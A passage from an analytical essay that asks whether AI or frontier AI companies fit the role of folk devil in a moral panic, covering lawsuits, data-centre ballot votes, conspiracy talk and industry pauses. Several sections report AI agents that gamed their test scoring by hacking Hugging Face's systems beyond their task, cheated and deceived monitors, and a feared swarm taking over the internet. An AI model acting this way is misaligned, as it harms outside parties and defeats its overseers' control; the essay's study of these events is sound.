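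In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, METR's investigators wrote about the agents much as detectives write about suspects. They describe what the agents knew, what they believed about the scoring and how they reasoned about joining an attack that they recognised as outside their task. The report does not call the agents wicked, and notes that the people who built the test had included impossible tasks by accident. It says little about OpenAI's own guilt because the company's handling of the incident and its planned remedies were outside the scope. A reader's comment under a copy of the report called the terms of access extremely restrictive and asked for the kind of independence that American air-crash investigators have.

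OpenAI published its own account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), on the same day, 26 August. It describes "dangerous actions that no human directed", and its longest explanation is about misalignment in the models. Luccioni and LaCroix object to something close to this, and use the incident as an example of a company's security failures being treated as quirks of machine behaviour.

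However, OpenAI also criticizes itself a good deal in the same statement. It had not run its usual monitoring on these tests, and it estimates that its current monitoring would have raised the alarm more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face's systems. One of its teams had noticed some of the warning signs in late May. During training, OpenAI had unintentionally rewarded agents for increasingly elaborate cheating. The tests were also partly at fault. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another. Luccioni and LaCroix understate the break-in in a footnote, describing agents that "accessed the Internet in order to examine datasets".

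Some agents declined to join the attack. OpenAI quotes one whose written reasoning called it "clearly unethical" and another that rejected it as "clearly infrastructure hacking". Another reader of the METR report wanted the name of an agent that had refused, so that people could honour it, which is recognition that *Daily Mirror* readers did not seek for well-behaved Mods in 1964.

Journalists focused on the agents. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, wrote of agents that escaped OpenAI's control, though the rest of the headline was about what the company had still not disclosed, and the photograph showed Altman. CalMatters' *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026) kept the word "rogue" but put it in quotation marks.

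Government lawyers blamed OpenAI directly. In August, Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* announced a letter from 15 states that accused the company of failing to test its technology responsibly. The states told it to keep its records, protect employees who reported wrongdoing, and stop the tests until it could show they were safe. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued on 16 November. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that Bonta alleges OpenAI knowingly developed advanced models without the necessary safeguards and misled the public about safety. He wants a judge to make the company change its practices and give up any profits from them. His lawsuit also calls OpenAI a public nuisance, according to Scripps News' *California AG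 calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026).

Bonta told reporters, "I reject the notion that we can pass off the blame to machines" (Wells, 2026, *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public*). But his complaint also alleges that OpenAI's models cheat, try to deceive those who monitor them and engage in "malicious" behaviour. These allegations support his case against the company, because the more dangerous the agents are, the worse it was to build them and test them carelessly. Luccioni and LaCroix expect a frightening picture of AI to shield its makers, but in this lawsuit it is part of the case against OpenAI. Bonta is also doing roughly what they recommend by applying existing law to an AI company as he would to any other.

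The finding about manual mode may help explain why the "rogue" story did so little to protect OpenAI. The company had monitoring available but had not switched it on, so it is easy to imagine a person stopping the agents in time. If no such safeguard had existed, more of the blame might have stayed with the machines.

### Harm without malice

Concern about advanced AI may have no villain. José Picardo, a consultant who advises schools, gave one part of *AI and the anatomy of a moral panic* (Picardo, 2026) the heading "A panic without a face". In the staff meetings Picardo describes, the fear ranges from what to do about homework to whether AI will end the human race, often with very little in between. It would be hard to blame one villain for all of that. Picardo's evidence is two years of conversations in schools and a comparison with past panics, so it is better evidence about teachers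 than about the public. But two well-known arguments for worrying about AI also leave out a villain by design.

The argument from misalignment does not require a malicious machine. OpenAI illustrates it with an old experiment in which a program learned to play a boat-racing game. The program earned points by hitting targets along the course, and it scored well by repeatedly circling back to the same targets without finishing the race. It did this because its designers had rewarded something that was not quite what they wanted.

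In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, argue that AI could cause human extinction without hating anyone. Engineers do not write out a modern AI's aims. They train it by adjusting billions of numbers until it performs well, and the drives it ends up with need only have coincided with good performance during training. Similarly, evolution gave people a taste for sweetness because sugar provided energy, and people later invented sweeteners with no energy in them. In their argument, a machine much more capable than its makers, with aims that had drifted in the same way, would find uses for the matter and energy that humans live on, and people would die as a side effect, much as ants do when builders dig foundations.

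This account fits the Hugging Face agents better than Bonta's word "malicious" does. They were working towards a passing score, and a company unconnected to the test was in the way. They gained nothing by it, because they were trying to get round a check on their methods that OpenAI's scoring program did not perform. Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, gave her personal view in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, calling the episode "a major warning shot", which suggests something to heed rather than punish. METR's next request was in the same spirit. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants outside investigators to be able to search a company's training data and rerun the models, to find out where such behaviour comes from.

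The argument removes blame only from the machine, though. A reader who accepts every step may well be angrier with the engineers than before, because they are building something they do not understand. Yudkowsky and Soares compare AI engineers to alchemists and openly scorn some of their safety plans. Misalignment fits poorly in a story about an evil robot but could easily be part of a story about reckless people, whether or not that story is fair.

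### A race that nobody can leave

The other argument is that the people are not to blame either. Its best-known statement is *Meditations on Moloch* (2014), an essay by the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander about situations in which competition leaves everyone worse off.

One of its examples is a lake with a thousand fish farms, each with a different owner. In clean water a farm makes $1,000 a month. Each farm's waste costs every farm on the lake $1 a month, so if nobody filters, profits fall to zero. A filter costs $300 a month. If every owner runs one, the water stays clean and each farm makes $700. If one owner then switches off his filter, he makes $999 and the rest make $699. Others copy him. Once 400 have switched off, they make $600 each, less than when everyone filtered, and the 600 owners still running filters make only $300. At every stage an owner who switches off saves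 $300 and loses $1, so it is in his interest to do so even though it ruins the lake. Alexander's example does not require any owner to be unusually greedy, and an unselfish owner who kept filtering would go bankrupt sooner.

If one AI company spent another six months on safety testing and its rivals did not, it would lose ground to them, and the danger they pose would remain. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore ask for an international ban, since the other companies would continue if only one stopped. If this is right, hating the head of any one company is pointless, because a successor would face the same choice.

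How far competition excuses a company depends on whether the company really has no choice. The fish-farm example has a thousand farms on one lake, but there are only a handful of frontier companies, few enough to negotiate with one another. After the break-in, OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models and kept its largest planned run of that kind on hold, at what it called significant cost. This shows that a leading company can slow down for a while and survive, so "we had to" is not a complete defence. A pause of that length does not refute the argument from competition, which is about what competitors can keep up over years.

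The two sides in the California case disagree over much the same point. Bonta calls the attack "the predictable result of an internal culture at OpenAI" that puts growth and speed ahead of safety. According to Boone's report, OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit seemed to single the company out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. Bonta blames the company's character for haste that Alexander would attribute to competition. The third of the five features of a folk devil depends on this difference, and people who start from the same facts can disagree about it.

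Alexander named his essay after a demon. Moloch is the god to whom ancient peoples were said to sacrifice their children, and Alexander borrowed him from Allen Ginsberg's poem *Howl*. He explains that nobody believes a demon is responsible, and that picturing the system as a person helps readers notice that no one is behind it. Still, a bad incentive evidently had to be named and personified before people would remember it.

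### The technology against the five features

AI itself makes a poor folk devil. The name covers a cancer scanner, a chatbot and an imagined superintelligence, so accusers cannot recognise AI by it as they could recognise a Mod. Much of the public sees redeeming traits in AI, and even among the Hugging Face agents, some refused to take part. Some accusers blame its character, with words such as "rogue" and "malicious", though those who argue more carefully for alarm say it has no ill will.

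The technology fits the role better as a symbol of decline. CaMP Anthropology's contributors examined American news stories about AI and settled on the theme of "erosion", especially of democracy, although the word came from ChatGPT's summary of the articles. Marginality scarcely applies, because a program has no social standing to lose and people attribute enormous power to it.

The technology can be the threat in a moral panic, as sugar was in Denmark, without being its folk devil. The arguments without a villain show that a person can fear AI intensely and consistently while blaming nobody. But in the one case where machines plainly caused a great deal of harm, officials in at least 16 American states blamed a company within a few months.

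## Are the frontier companies and their leaders the folk devil?

The state officials who pursued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in blamed it mostly for its conduct, such as testing dangerous models without its usual monitoring. A fine or a change of practice should in principle satisfy people who blame a company for a decision or a broken rule. The charge that its founders are greedy, or don't care whether other people live, is much harder to answer. People who blame character treat a decision mainly as a sign of what sort of person would make it. Only this kind of blame makes a folk devil, but critics of the frontier companies often mix it with blame for conduct, sometimes within a sentence.

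### What voters had against data centres

Most people will never meet an AI executive, but a company may want to build a data centre near their home. On 3 November 2026, the day of the midterm elections, Americans voted on 41 local measures in ten states to restrict data centre construction, according to a CNBC count quoted in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry lost 40 of these votes and won only in Harwood, North Dakota, according to Stanciuc's *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes* (2026). Mahoney's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026) reports that voters elsewhere either banned data centres or stopped every one planned in their municipality.

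Mahoney adds that 77 per cent of voters rejected data centre development. The figure isn't national, and more than half of the measures began as citizens' initiatives, so many of the votes took place where opponents had already organised. Still, the opposition reaches beyond a few towns. Luccioni and LaCroix note that authorities in San Francisco, New York State and Thailand, among other places, had temporarily halted construction.

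The opponents talked mainly about money and land. Jamil Davis, an organiser with Black Voters Matter in northern Florida, told Mahoney that people brought up utility bills and data centres at almost every door. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) lists concerns about energy bills, land use and local control. People raise the same objections to warehouses and chicken farms, and can do so without thinking that anyone is wicked.

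Some of the complaints did have a culprit. Davis also said, "They're choosing marginalized and predominantly Black communities to build data centers." This accuses somebody of a pattern of choices, which is closer to a judgment of character than a complaint about a bill is. Mahoney traces much of the national movement to Memphis, Tennessee, where Black-led groups challenged the pollution and lack of public oversight at a facility belonging to Elon Musk's company xAI. The residents of Memphis could blame a particular company with a famous owner. They were also the marginal party in the dispute, whereas in Cohen's account the marginal people get the blame.

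In Texas some of the anger fell on public officials. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) quotes Matthew Rodriguez, an organiser in El Paso, who said rural voters had understood that "the same people who are closing our schools" were giving billions to data centres. His "billions" had some basis, since the research group Good Jobs First projects that the state's sales tax exemption for data centres will cost nearly $3.3 billion. James Talarico, the Democrat who won the Senate race, wants to end the exemption.

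Voters mostly attacked the bills and the buildings, and only sometimes the companies. But data centres have become a symbol of AI. Mahoney points out that streaming television and social media need them too, yet a proposal for one now immediately brings to mind AI and people's feelings about it. This resembles the last of Cohen's three steps, when a scooter alone was enough to provoke hostility. A blanket ban also suggests that voters object to data centres in general, whatever terms a developer might offer.

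However, people connected the scooter directly with its rider. They may connect a planned data centre with Meta, a property developer, the electricity company or the councillors who approved it. Voters can reject the building without deciding which of these they are angry with.

### Goldberg's case for a moral panic

In *Beware the moral panic over AI data centers* (August 2026), the columnist Jonah Goldberg argues that the whole fight over data centers is a moral panic. He compares it to the 1980s alarm over the role-playing game Dungeons & Dragons, which began with a player's suicide and ended with Christian groups warning that the game exposed children to demons.

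Goldberg cites a poll in which more people would rather have a nuclear power plant or a steel factory in their community than a data centre, a preference he calls "bonkers". He also gives more extreme examples. *War Room*, the right-wing broadcaster Steve Bannon's programme, described data centres as "weapons labs" for use on Americans, and its technology correspondent likened them to the embryonic "neurons of the Antichrist". A Kentucky farmer who had turned down $26 million for her land said that vibrations from data centres could raise people's cortisol, a stress hormone.

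Goldberg concedes that data centres are ugly, use a lot of water (though less than some people claim) and can raise electricity rates. He also grants that someone frightened of what AI will do to jobs or to society might have some reason to take it out on a data centre. He thinks his case still holds because moral panics often "turbocharge" legitimate worries. He is right about that, and Cohen made the same point.

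But then the argument depends on how much people exaggerate, and Goldberg gives no figures for water or electricity. The reasons voters gave reporters in November were mostly ones he had already granted. His strangest examples come from one broadcaster's programme and one farmer. Even the poll is less odd than he makes it sound, because a nuclear plant produces electricity and a steel factory employs people, while a data centre uses so much power that its neighbours worry about their bills.

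Goldberg's column also has few folk devils. On Bannon's programme, the Antichrist is the machine itself. The harshest criticism of companies comes from Greg Abbott, then the Republican governor of Texas, who in November 2025 had boasted of a $40 billion investment by Google. By the summer he was telling ABC that the technology firms had "basically dug their own grave" by failing to win over local communities, and that they had got "the backlash they deserve". His words were harsh, but he was blaming the firms for neglecting local people. Abbott lost the election to Gina Hinojosa, who had urged him to impose a moratorium on data centres.

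If opponents are exaggerating, Goldberg may have found a panic in the looser sense, with a condition as the threat. He has not shown that it meets the hostility criterion.

### Executives quoted against themselves

The companies were a much clearer target in San Francisco on 12 November, when four nonprofit groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies. The groups want a judge to stop all five from developing or deploying new AI models, according to *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026). They are suing under California's unfair competition law and say the companies are endangering public health and interfering with other people's property, including computer systems.

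Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and The Alliance for Secure AI's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) begins with the Hugging Face attack. It then describes later incidents in which, the groups allege, AI agents tried to hack a university's digital library and sent a false report to the Philadelphia police. The fourth paragraph reads, in full, "Defendants must be stopped."

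The plaintiffs then turn to what the executives have said over the years:

- Sam Altman said in 2015 that "AI will probably most likely lead to the end of the world", and that in the meantime "there will be great companies created".
- Dario Amodei put the risk of AI's future going "really, really badly" at about 25 per cent.
- Elon Musk compared developing AI to "summoning the demon".
- Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote of "making sure humanity maintains control over superintelligence".

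They also cite Anthropic's stock market filing, amended that same week, in which the company warned that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident.

The plaintiffs in San Francisco are unusual in taking their villains' views seriously. The prosecutor at Clacton told the court that the defendants had no views on any serious subject, whereas these plaintiffs quote the defendants and agree with them: "Unfortunately, Defendants are not wrong." They use the quotations chiefly to show that the defendants knew of the danger. A company that sells something dangerous without realising it has been careless, while one that has announced the danger and carries on is reckless or worse. Knowing of the danger makes the conduct more blameworthy, but the accusation is still about conduct, and the plaintiffs do not need to prove that anybody wanted the harm.

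Besides proving knowledge, the chosen quotations could easily leave a reader with an opinion of the men as well as of their decisions. Altman's remark about great companies sounds like a joke, and he made it more than a decade ago, but in a legal complaint it suggests that he was weighing the end of the world against a business opportunity. Amodei's 25 per cent looks different beside the other half of the estimate, a three in four chance that things go well, which Swenson includes.

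The plaintiffs' list of unlawful practices also makes conduct and character hard to separate. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), there are five:

- letting AI systems improve themselves repeatedly,
- developing artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that matches people at most mental tasks) or superintelligence,
- deploying advanced systems that pose catastrophic risks,
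- deploying systems that hack other people's computers,
- deploying systems that can escape their developers' control.

A frontier company could stop its systems from hacking other people's computers and remain the same company. Building artificial general intelligence is closer to being its purpose, so a court that forbade it would be condemning what the company exists to do.

Even so, most of this looks like ordinary accountability. The plaintiffs are asking for a court order, which the companies can oppose in court. They have sued five competitors together without casting any one of them as the main villain. Under Hayle's comparative test, AI companies would have to be singled out for more hostility than other dangerous industries attract. The plaintiffs say instead that these companies have enjoyed unusual leniency, and object that no other industry may treat its own unsafe products "as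 inevitable". A judge may still think a freeze on the whole frontier too drastic, but the request is only weak evidence of demonisation when the defendants themselves describe the danger as drastic.

### Greed and oligarchs

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, had sued OpenAI in June 2026 over the safety of ChatGPT, in much more heated language. The Florida Department of Legal Affairs alleges that the chatbot addicted children, aided mass shooters and encouraged vulnerable people to kill themselves. It attributes all of this to the defendants' "insatiable quest to win the AI arms race and amass large fortunes".

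"Insatiable" describes OpenAI's appetite, so the word could still apply if the company changed how ChatGPT answers a suicidal teenager. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* rests more on a particular decision about how to test dangerous models, though it also brings in the company's culture. But lawyers routinely give a defendant a motive, and greed is the obvious one for a business. Florida is suing under a law against deceptive and unfair trade practices, so a judge can decide whether OpenAI misled its customers without deciding whether Altman is greedy.

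Outside the courts, the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, writes in its 2025 report *Artificial Power* of "tech oligarchs" whose vision requires "the unraveling of core social, political, and economic fabrics". One chapter is called "AI's False Gods". The description of the oligarchs has two features of a folk devil, since it gives a type of person a disreputable name and blames that type for social, political, and economic decline.

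Most of the institute's analysis, however, concerns the structure of the industry rather than the oligarchs themselves. A few firms own the computing power and the data, start-ups depend on them, and investors reward size. The institute wants people to ask less whether ChatGPT is useful and more whether OpenAI's unaccountable power, tied to Microsoft's monopoly, is good for society. If Altman retired, nearly all of this criticism would apply to his successor, so the argument fits the idea of a folk devil less well than the institute's vocabulary does.

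After the midterms, Senator Ed Markey said that technology chief executives would need to "plant new forests for all of the subpoenas", as Stanciuc reports. Markey was plainly mocking them, but a subpoena is an order to produce documents or testify, which is a very ordinary form of accountability.

The executives don't fit a single stereotype either. In Memphis, Musk appears as the owner of a polluting plant. The quotations in the San Francisco complaint make Altman seem flippant and Amodei seem like someone who calculates the odds of disaster and continues his work. Zuckerberg makes little impression, with quoted phrases such as "many important concerns". A critic could describe an AI executive as rich and powerful, but might need to know which one was meant to say more.

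### From self-interest to a secret plot

Benjamin Dow, who studies belief in conspiracy theories at Southern Methodist University, has tried to say where fair criticism of AI stops. In *Don't let reasonable fear about AI's harms slip into another form*, published in The Skeptic in November 2026, he defines a conspiracy theory as one that explains events by a secret plot among powerful people with malevolent aims. Such theories are sometimes true, because organisations do conceal things and coordinate in secret. They become a problem when believers accept no other explanation and treat any evidence against the plot as further proof of it.

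Dow thinks it reasonable to suspect that AI companies withhold information or act in their own interest. Conspiracy theorists go much further and believe that the companies are building AI in order to destroy jobs, so that citizens will depend on a universal basic income, a regular payment from the state to everyone. Critics who see the companies as selfish rather than evil may expect the same unemployment, but they think the companies will accept it to make money, not that they want it.

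By this standard, Bannon's talk of "weapons labs" is clearly a conspiracy theory if he means that companies secretly intend to use them against Americans. Florida's "insatiable quest" is a reasonable accusation, because greed is self-interest and requires no plot. The San Francisco complaint is even further from a conspiracy theory, since it relies on interviews, published writing and a stock market filing, and does not have to claim that the executives have hidden the danger.

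Dow finds the same habit among people who defend AI. President Trump dismissed talk of rogue AI as a "hoax" and called attempts to limit the technology and its data centres a "sick conspiracy" that would benefit China. Goldberg came close to this himself. He wrote that foreign governments had helped stir up opposition to fracking, and that it "would not shock" him to find something similar behind the campaign against data centres, but he offered no evidence for it. Suspecting this means treating farmers worried about their land as possible dupes of a hostile power, which is hardly more charitable than what they say about the companies.

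Dow thinks AI lends itself to conspiracy theories because people adopt them to make sense of uncertainty, to feel in control and to belong to a group, and AI stirs up all three needs. But he says the debate is only starting to acquire conspiratorial features, and he urges people to act before the beliefs take hold. He does not measure how many people hold them.

### The attack on Sam Altman's home

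In the worst case so far, a man allegedly tried to kill Sam Altman, the chief executive of an AI company. On 10 April 2026, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California's *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026), a 20-year-old who had travelled from Texas threw a Molotov cocktail at the chief executive's San Francisco home. Prosecutors say he then went to the company's headquarters, struck the glass doors with a chair, and said he had come to burn the place down and kill anyone inside. The attack injured nobody, according to Bloomberg's *Texas Man Charged With Attempted Murder of Sam Altman* (2026). The San Francisco district attorney added state charges, including attempted murder.

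The man pleaded not guilty. His lawyer said he had been suffering from acute psychosis at the time and was now receiving treatment, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). The federal charges carry up to 20 years in prison for attempting to destroy property and up to 10 for possessing an unregistered firearm. He is presumed innocent unless a court finds otherwise.

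The document that police say they found on him comes closest to portraying the executives as folk devils. Its author called for the killing of AI companies' chief executives and investors, and listed names and purported addresses. The author treated these people as a type, since an investor who had never made a decision about an AI model could be listed, and so blamed, simply for being an investor.

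Yet the document ends with a letter to the chief executive saying that if he lived, he should take it as a divine sign "to redeem yourself". The offer is grotesque, but it implies that the writer did not see him as a pure villain.

One man's alleged crime can't show what a society thinks, and millions of people who distrust Altman would be horrified by an attack on him. The press quickly typecast the suspect. Lozano and Oyekanmi's *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman* (2026) carried a headline that called him "a 20-year-old AI doomer". "Doomer" is a nickname for someone who expects AI to end in catastrophe.

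### Four features in part, and one not at all

The companies and their leaders fit the role better than the technology does. They are identifiable by name, although the executives share no common image like the Mod's. Some accusers blame their character, as Florida does when it alleges insatiable greed, but most of the pressure on them concerns conduct: a tax exemption, a careless test, a plan to build something dangerous. In the AI Now Institute's account of unravelling societies, they stand for wider decline. However, even the people suing to stop them credit them with a redeeming trait, telling the truth about the risk.

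The frontier companies and their leaders are not at all marginal. OpenAI was already worth $300 billion in the spring of 2025. The plaintiffs in San Francisco could quote so many of the executives' opinions because journalists had been asking for them for more than ten years. People with so much money and such a ready audience are the opposite of the soft target that Cohen thought a successful panic needs.

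## Can a company be the folk devil when it raises the alarm itself?

In Cohen's account of 1964, editors, magistrates and politicians raised the alarm about teenagers. Howard Becker used the term "moral entrepreneur" for someone who campaigns to have a thing recognised as a moral problem, and it would not have fitted the Mods. With AI, the same person can be both moral entrepreneur and folk devil. Dario Amodei runs one of the five companies that nonprofit groups in San Francisco want a judge to stop, and he is also among the best-known people warning about what such companies make.

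In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) described the agents that attacked Hugging Face as a "fanatically devoted collective". He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable and equally misaligned swarm could take over the entire internet through a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and perhaps cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He saw the problem as extending beyond OpenAI, since similar but less severe incidents had happened at Anthropic. He also knows that people have responded to such warnings by accusing Anthropic of hype, "doomerism" and regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it.

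### How alarm could pay

Luccioni and LaCroix develop this accusation furthest. They argue that the panic is inverted because the alarm comes mainly from the chief executives, chief scientists and major investors of the frontier companies, who gain from it.

Nobody fears that a feeble technology will end civilisation, so an executive who warns of this is also boasting to customers and investors that the technology is immensely powerful and probably inevitable.

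Raising the alarm attracts capital. Luccioni and LaCroix point out that the people who warn of catastrophe also ask for enormous investment, subsidised energy and looser environmental oversight, so that they can build faster than China. The danger becomes another reason to spend, because somebody has to pay for the safer version. Amodei's essays do combine promise and threat in this way. The September essay opens with the possibility of AI curing most major diseases within five to ten years. Even the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who wants companies to be able to slow down, finds such openings frustrating. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), he complains that Amodei asserts, without arguing for it, that AI can turn out well.

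Talk of catastrophe, such as a future system escaping control, also draws attention away from present harms involving water, electricity, working conditions, surveillance and the ownership of data. Luccioni and LaCroix base this argument on *Policing the Crisis*, in which Hall and colleagues argued that elites in unstable times direct public frustration at a visible stand-in for deeper failures. When attention shifts to catastrophe, people treat a political dispute as an engineering problem, which industry insiders have the most authority to solve.

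Finally, frightened people may support rules that favour established companies. A large company can afford a licence, a compliance department and any tests the law requires above a certain amount of computing power, but a small rival or a group of volunteers releasing free software may not.

Some of these steps could hold even if others fail. Luccioni and LaCroix argue for the first but give no evidence of how investors or customers respond to a warning. The claim about attention looks doubtful after the autumn of 2026, when extinction was in the news and voters still rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local ballots, mostly over bills and land. Whether a rule favours incumbents depends on how legislators write it, as Luccioni and LaCroix acknowledge. For example, Amodei wants the law to make frontier companies let in outside evaluators. That would barely affect a start-up far from the frontier,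 though it might discourage one from getting there.

### Clever marketing or terrible marketing

*How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026), written for AlgorithmWatch, a European group that investigates automated decision-making, makes the same case from history. In December 1953 the heads of several American cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York and decided to answer the evidence against smoking by asking for more research. Nuclear companies always played down the risk of a catastrophe, while AI executives play it up, which Kayser-Bril thinks works better.

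The evidence is mostly about timing. Kayser-Bril finds no mention of societal collapse in American and European policy documents on AI from 2016 and 2021. In March 2023, Elon Musk and other executives called for a moratorium on new language models, but none of them observed it. By September, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, was repeating a warning about extinction that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had signed. She was also praising the industry's voluntary rules in the United States. A few months later, according to Kayser-Bril, she pushed to weaken much of the European Union's AI Act.

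The sequence fits the theory, but it also fits more ordinary explanations. By 2023 ChatGPT had also given officials reason to worry. The call for a moratorium came from a nonprofit, the Future of Life Institute, and Amodei still thinks a pause made little sense then. Kayser-Bril doubts that the executives agreed on the strategy at a secret meeting, and thinks they more likely saw how powerful the story was and pushed ahead.

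Emily Bender, a linguist and one of the industry's best-known critics, told the BBC much the same for an article called "Why AI companies want you to be afraid of them". Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026) quotes her as calling the warnings part of a "pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power" that distracts people from environmental destruction and exploited labour.

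Hammer, writing from the political right, agrees that industry leaders are encouraging a moral panic about their own product but thinks they are hurting themselves. He summarises their message as a promise to take people's jobs and possibly end humanity, followed by a request for trust, and suggests that Harvard Business School teach it as an example of how not to sell things. But he suspects Musk of wanting regulation that would hold back competitors. He therefore accepts the last step of Luccioni and LaCroix's argument but rejects the first.

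Each side could be right about a different audience. The general public rated AI worse than Immigration and Customs Enforcement in the NBC poll, which seems to support Hammer. Investors and large business customers may take the same warning as a sign that falling behind would hurt them.

### The Acid House precedent

The closest precedent for courting a panic about one's own product comes from dance music. In 1988 British newspapers turned on Acid House, a style of electronic dance music, because of its association with the drug ecstasy. In *Rethinking 'Moral Panic' for Multi-Mediated Social Worlds* (1995), which also argues that folk devils now answer back, Angela McRobbie and Sarah Thornton found that parts of the music business had welcomed the outcry. Instrumental dance records had few stars for magazine covers, and the tabloid outrage gave record labels publicity they could not have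 bought. Teenagers also took the newspapers' disapproval as a sign that the music was worth hearing.

So people can profit from alarm about themselves, and the inversion that Luccioni and LaCroix describe is less new than they suggest. But the Acid House promoters left the warnings to the newspapers, and profited because their customers enjoyed being shocking. A hospital choosing an AI supplier is not attracted by danger. Publicity of this kind is also hard to stop, and in 1990 Parliament raised the maximum fine for holding an unlicensed party to £20,000.

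### People with nothing to sell

Much of the alarm comes from people without a product to sell, which suggests that it is not only marketing. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), who reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI, list Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most respected scientists in the field, among those who signed the public warnings of 2023. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares work for a nonprofit institute and want an international ban. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts the course of AI, would put off superintelligence until 2040 (Axios, *First look*, 2026), a date no company trying to sell it would choose.

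Some of the most frightened people regard the companies as opponents. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that more than 100 protesters gathered outside Anthropic's headquarters on the day its shares began trading. They wanted a ban on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build more capable successors. Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from the company over safety, spoke to them. A few days earlier, a coalition organised by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab.

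These people are independent, but they may still be wrong. Bareis and colleagues found many bold and poorly supported claims in the papers they read, and they think that eminent signatories give the warnings more legitimacy and media attention. They also describe a "strategic opportunism" among Silicon Valley figures, including Musk and Altman, whose alarming claims bring them attention, political power and venture capital. But executives can exploit a fear they did not invent, so marketing may explain why a company repeats the warning without explaining why the warning exists.

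Employees of the companies are a harder case, because they have a stake but may also know more. In July 2026 more than 1,100 people at frontier companies, including Amodei, signed a statement asking the American government to support an international effort to pace AI development. The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) lists the objections that followed, including that the statement was virtue signalling and that it was odd to ask Washington to stop work the industry could in theory stop itself. The signatories answered that competition prevents any company from slowing down alone, as in Alexander's lake of fish farms. One of them, Leo Gao of OpenAI, compared the coming "intelligence explosion" to a "runaway nuclear chain reaction", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

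### What the companies gave up

Warnings are easy to make, so it matters whether the companies gave anything up to act on them. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model, the first and usually the largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted the time mainly to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the learned numbers that a thief would need to copy it. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him calling the delay "very substantial", because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay.

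Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models, as Eadicicco reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026). According to Nolan, the company had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others from the teams that build its models.

OpenAI's pause in training over the summer is weaker evidence, because it followed the Hugging Face break-in. According to Axios, Altman called the break-in the first security breach he had experienced "viscerally" and said it forced the company to stop. He later told a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society has time to prepare for new capabilities. But a company whose agents have just attacked another company has good reason to halt training, whether or not it believes AI could end the world.

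The AI Futures Project welcomed Anthropic's announcement but thought the delay would achieve very little. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though he thinks the model behind this figure slightly understates the effect. The six-week delay has such a small effect because Anthropic's research continues during it.

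Lifland sees more value in another step, a waiting period before a company may use a new model to help build the next one. Anthropic is experimenting with a 14-day wait. Lifland estimates that if it kept this up throughout the rapid self-improvement he expects, the wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Amodei suggests that the law should require 60 to 90 days, which Lifland estimates would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five. All these figures are medians of wide distributions. Lifland himself wants AI research and development to pause as soon as possible while governments negotiate.

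Two or three days is how much time everybody else gained, not how much Anthropic lost. A company could lose a lot of revenue through a delay that hardly affects when AI becomes dangerous. But if its research barely slows, its lead over its rivals has probably shrunk by less than six weeks.

Nolan reports that Anthropic's shares rose by roughly 7 per cent when the market opened after the announcement. This seems to support Luccioni and LaCroix, but only weakly, because it reflects a single morning's trading. Rumours had also spread over the weekend that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in using AI to defeat encryption. Some experts dismissed them, but they may have affected the price as much as the delay did.

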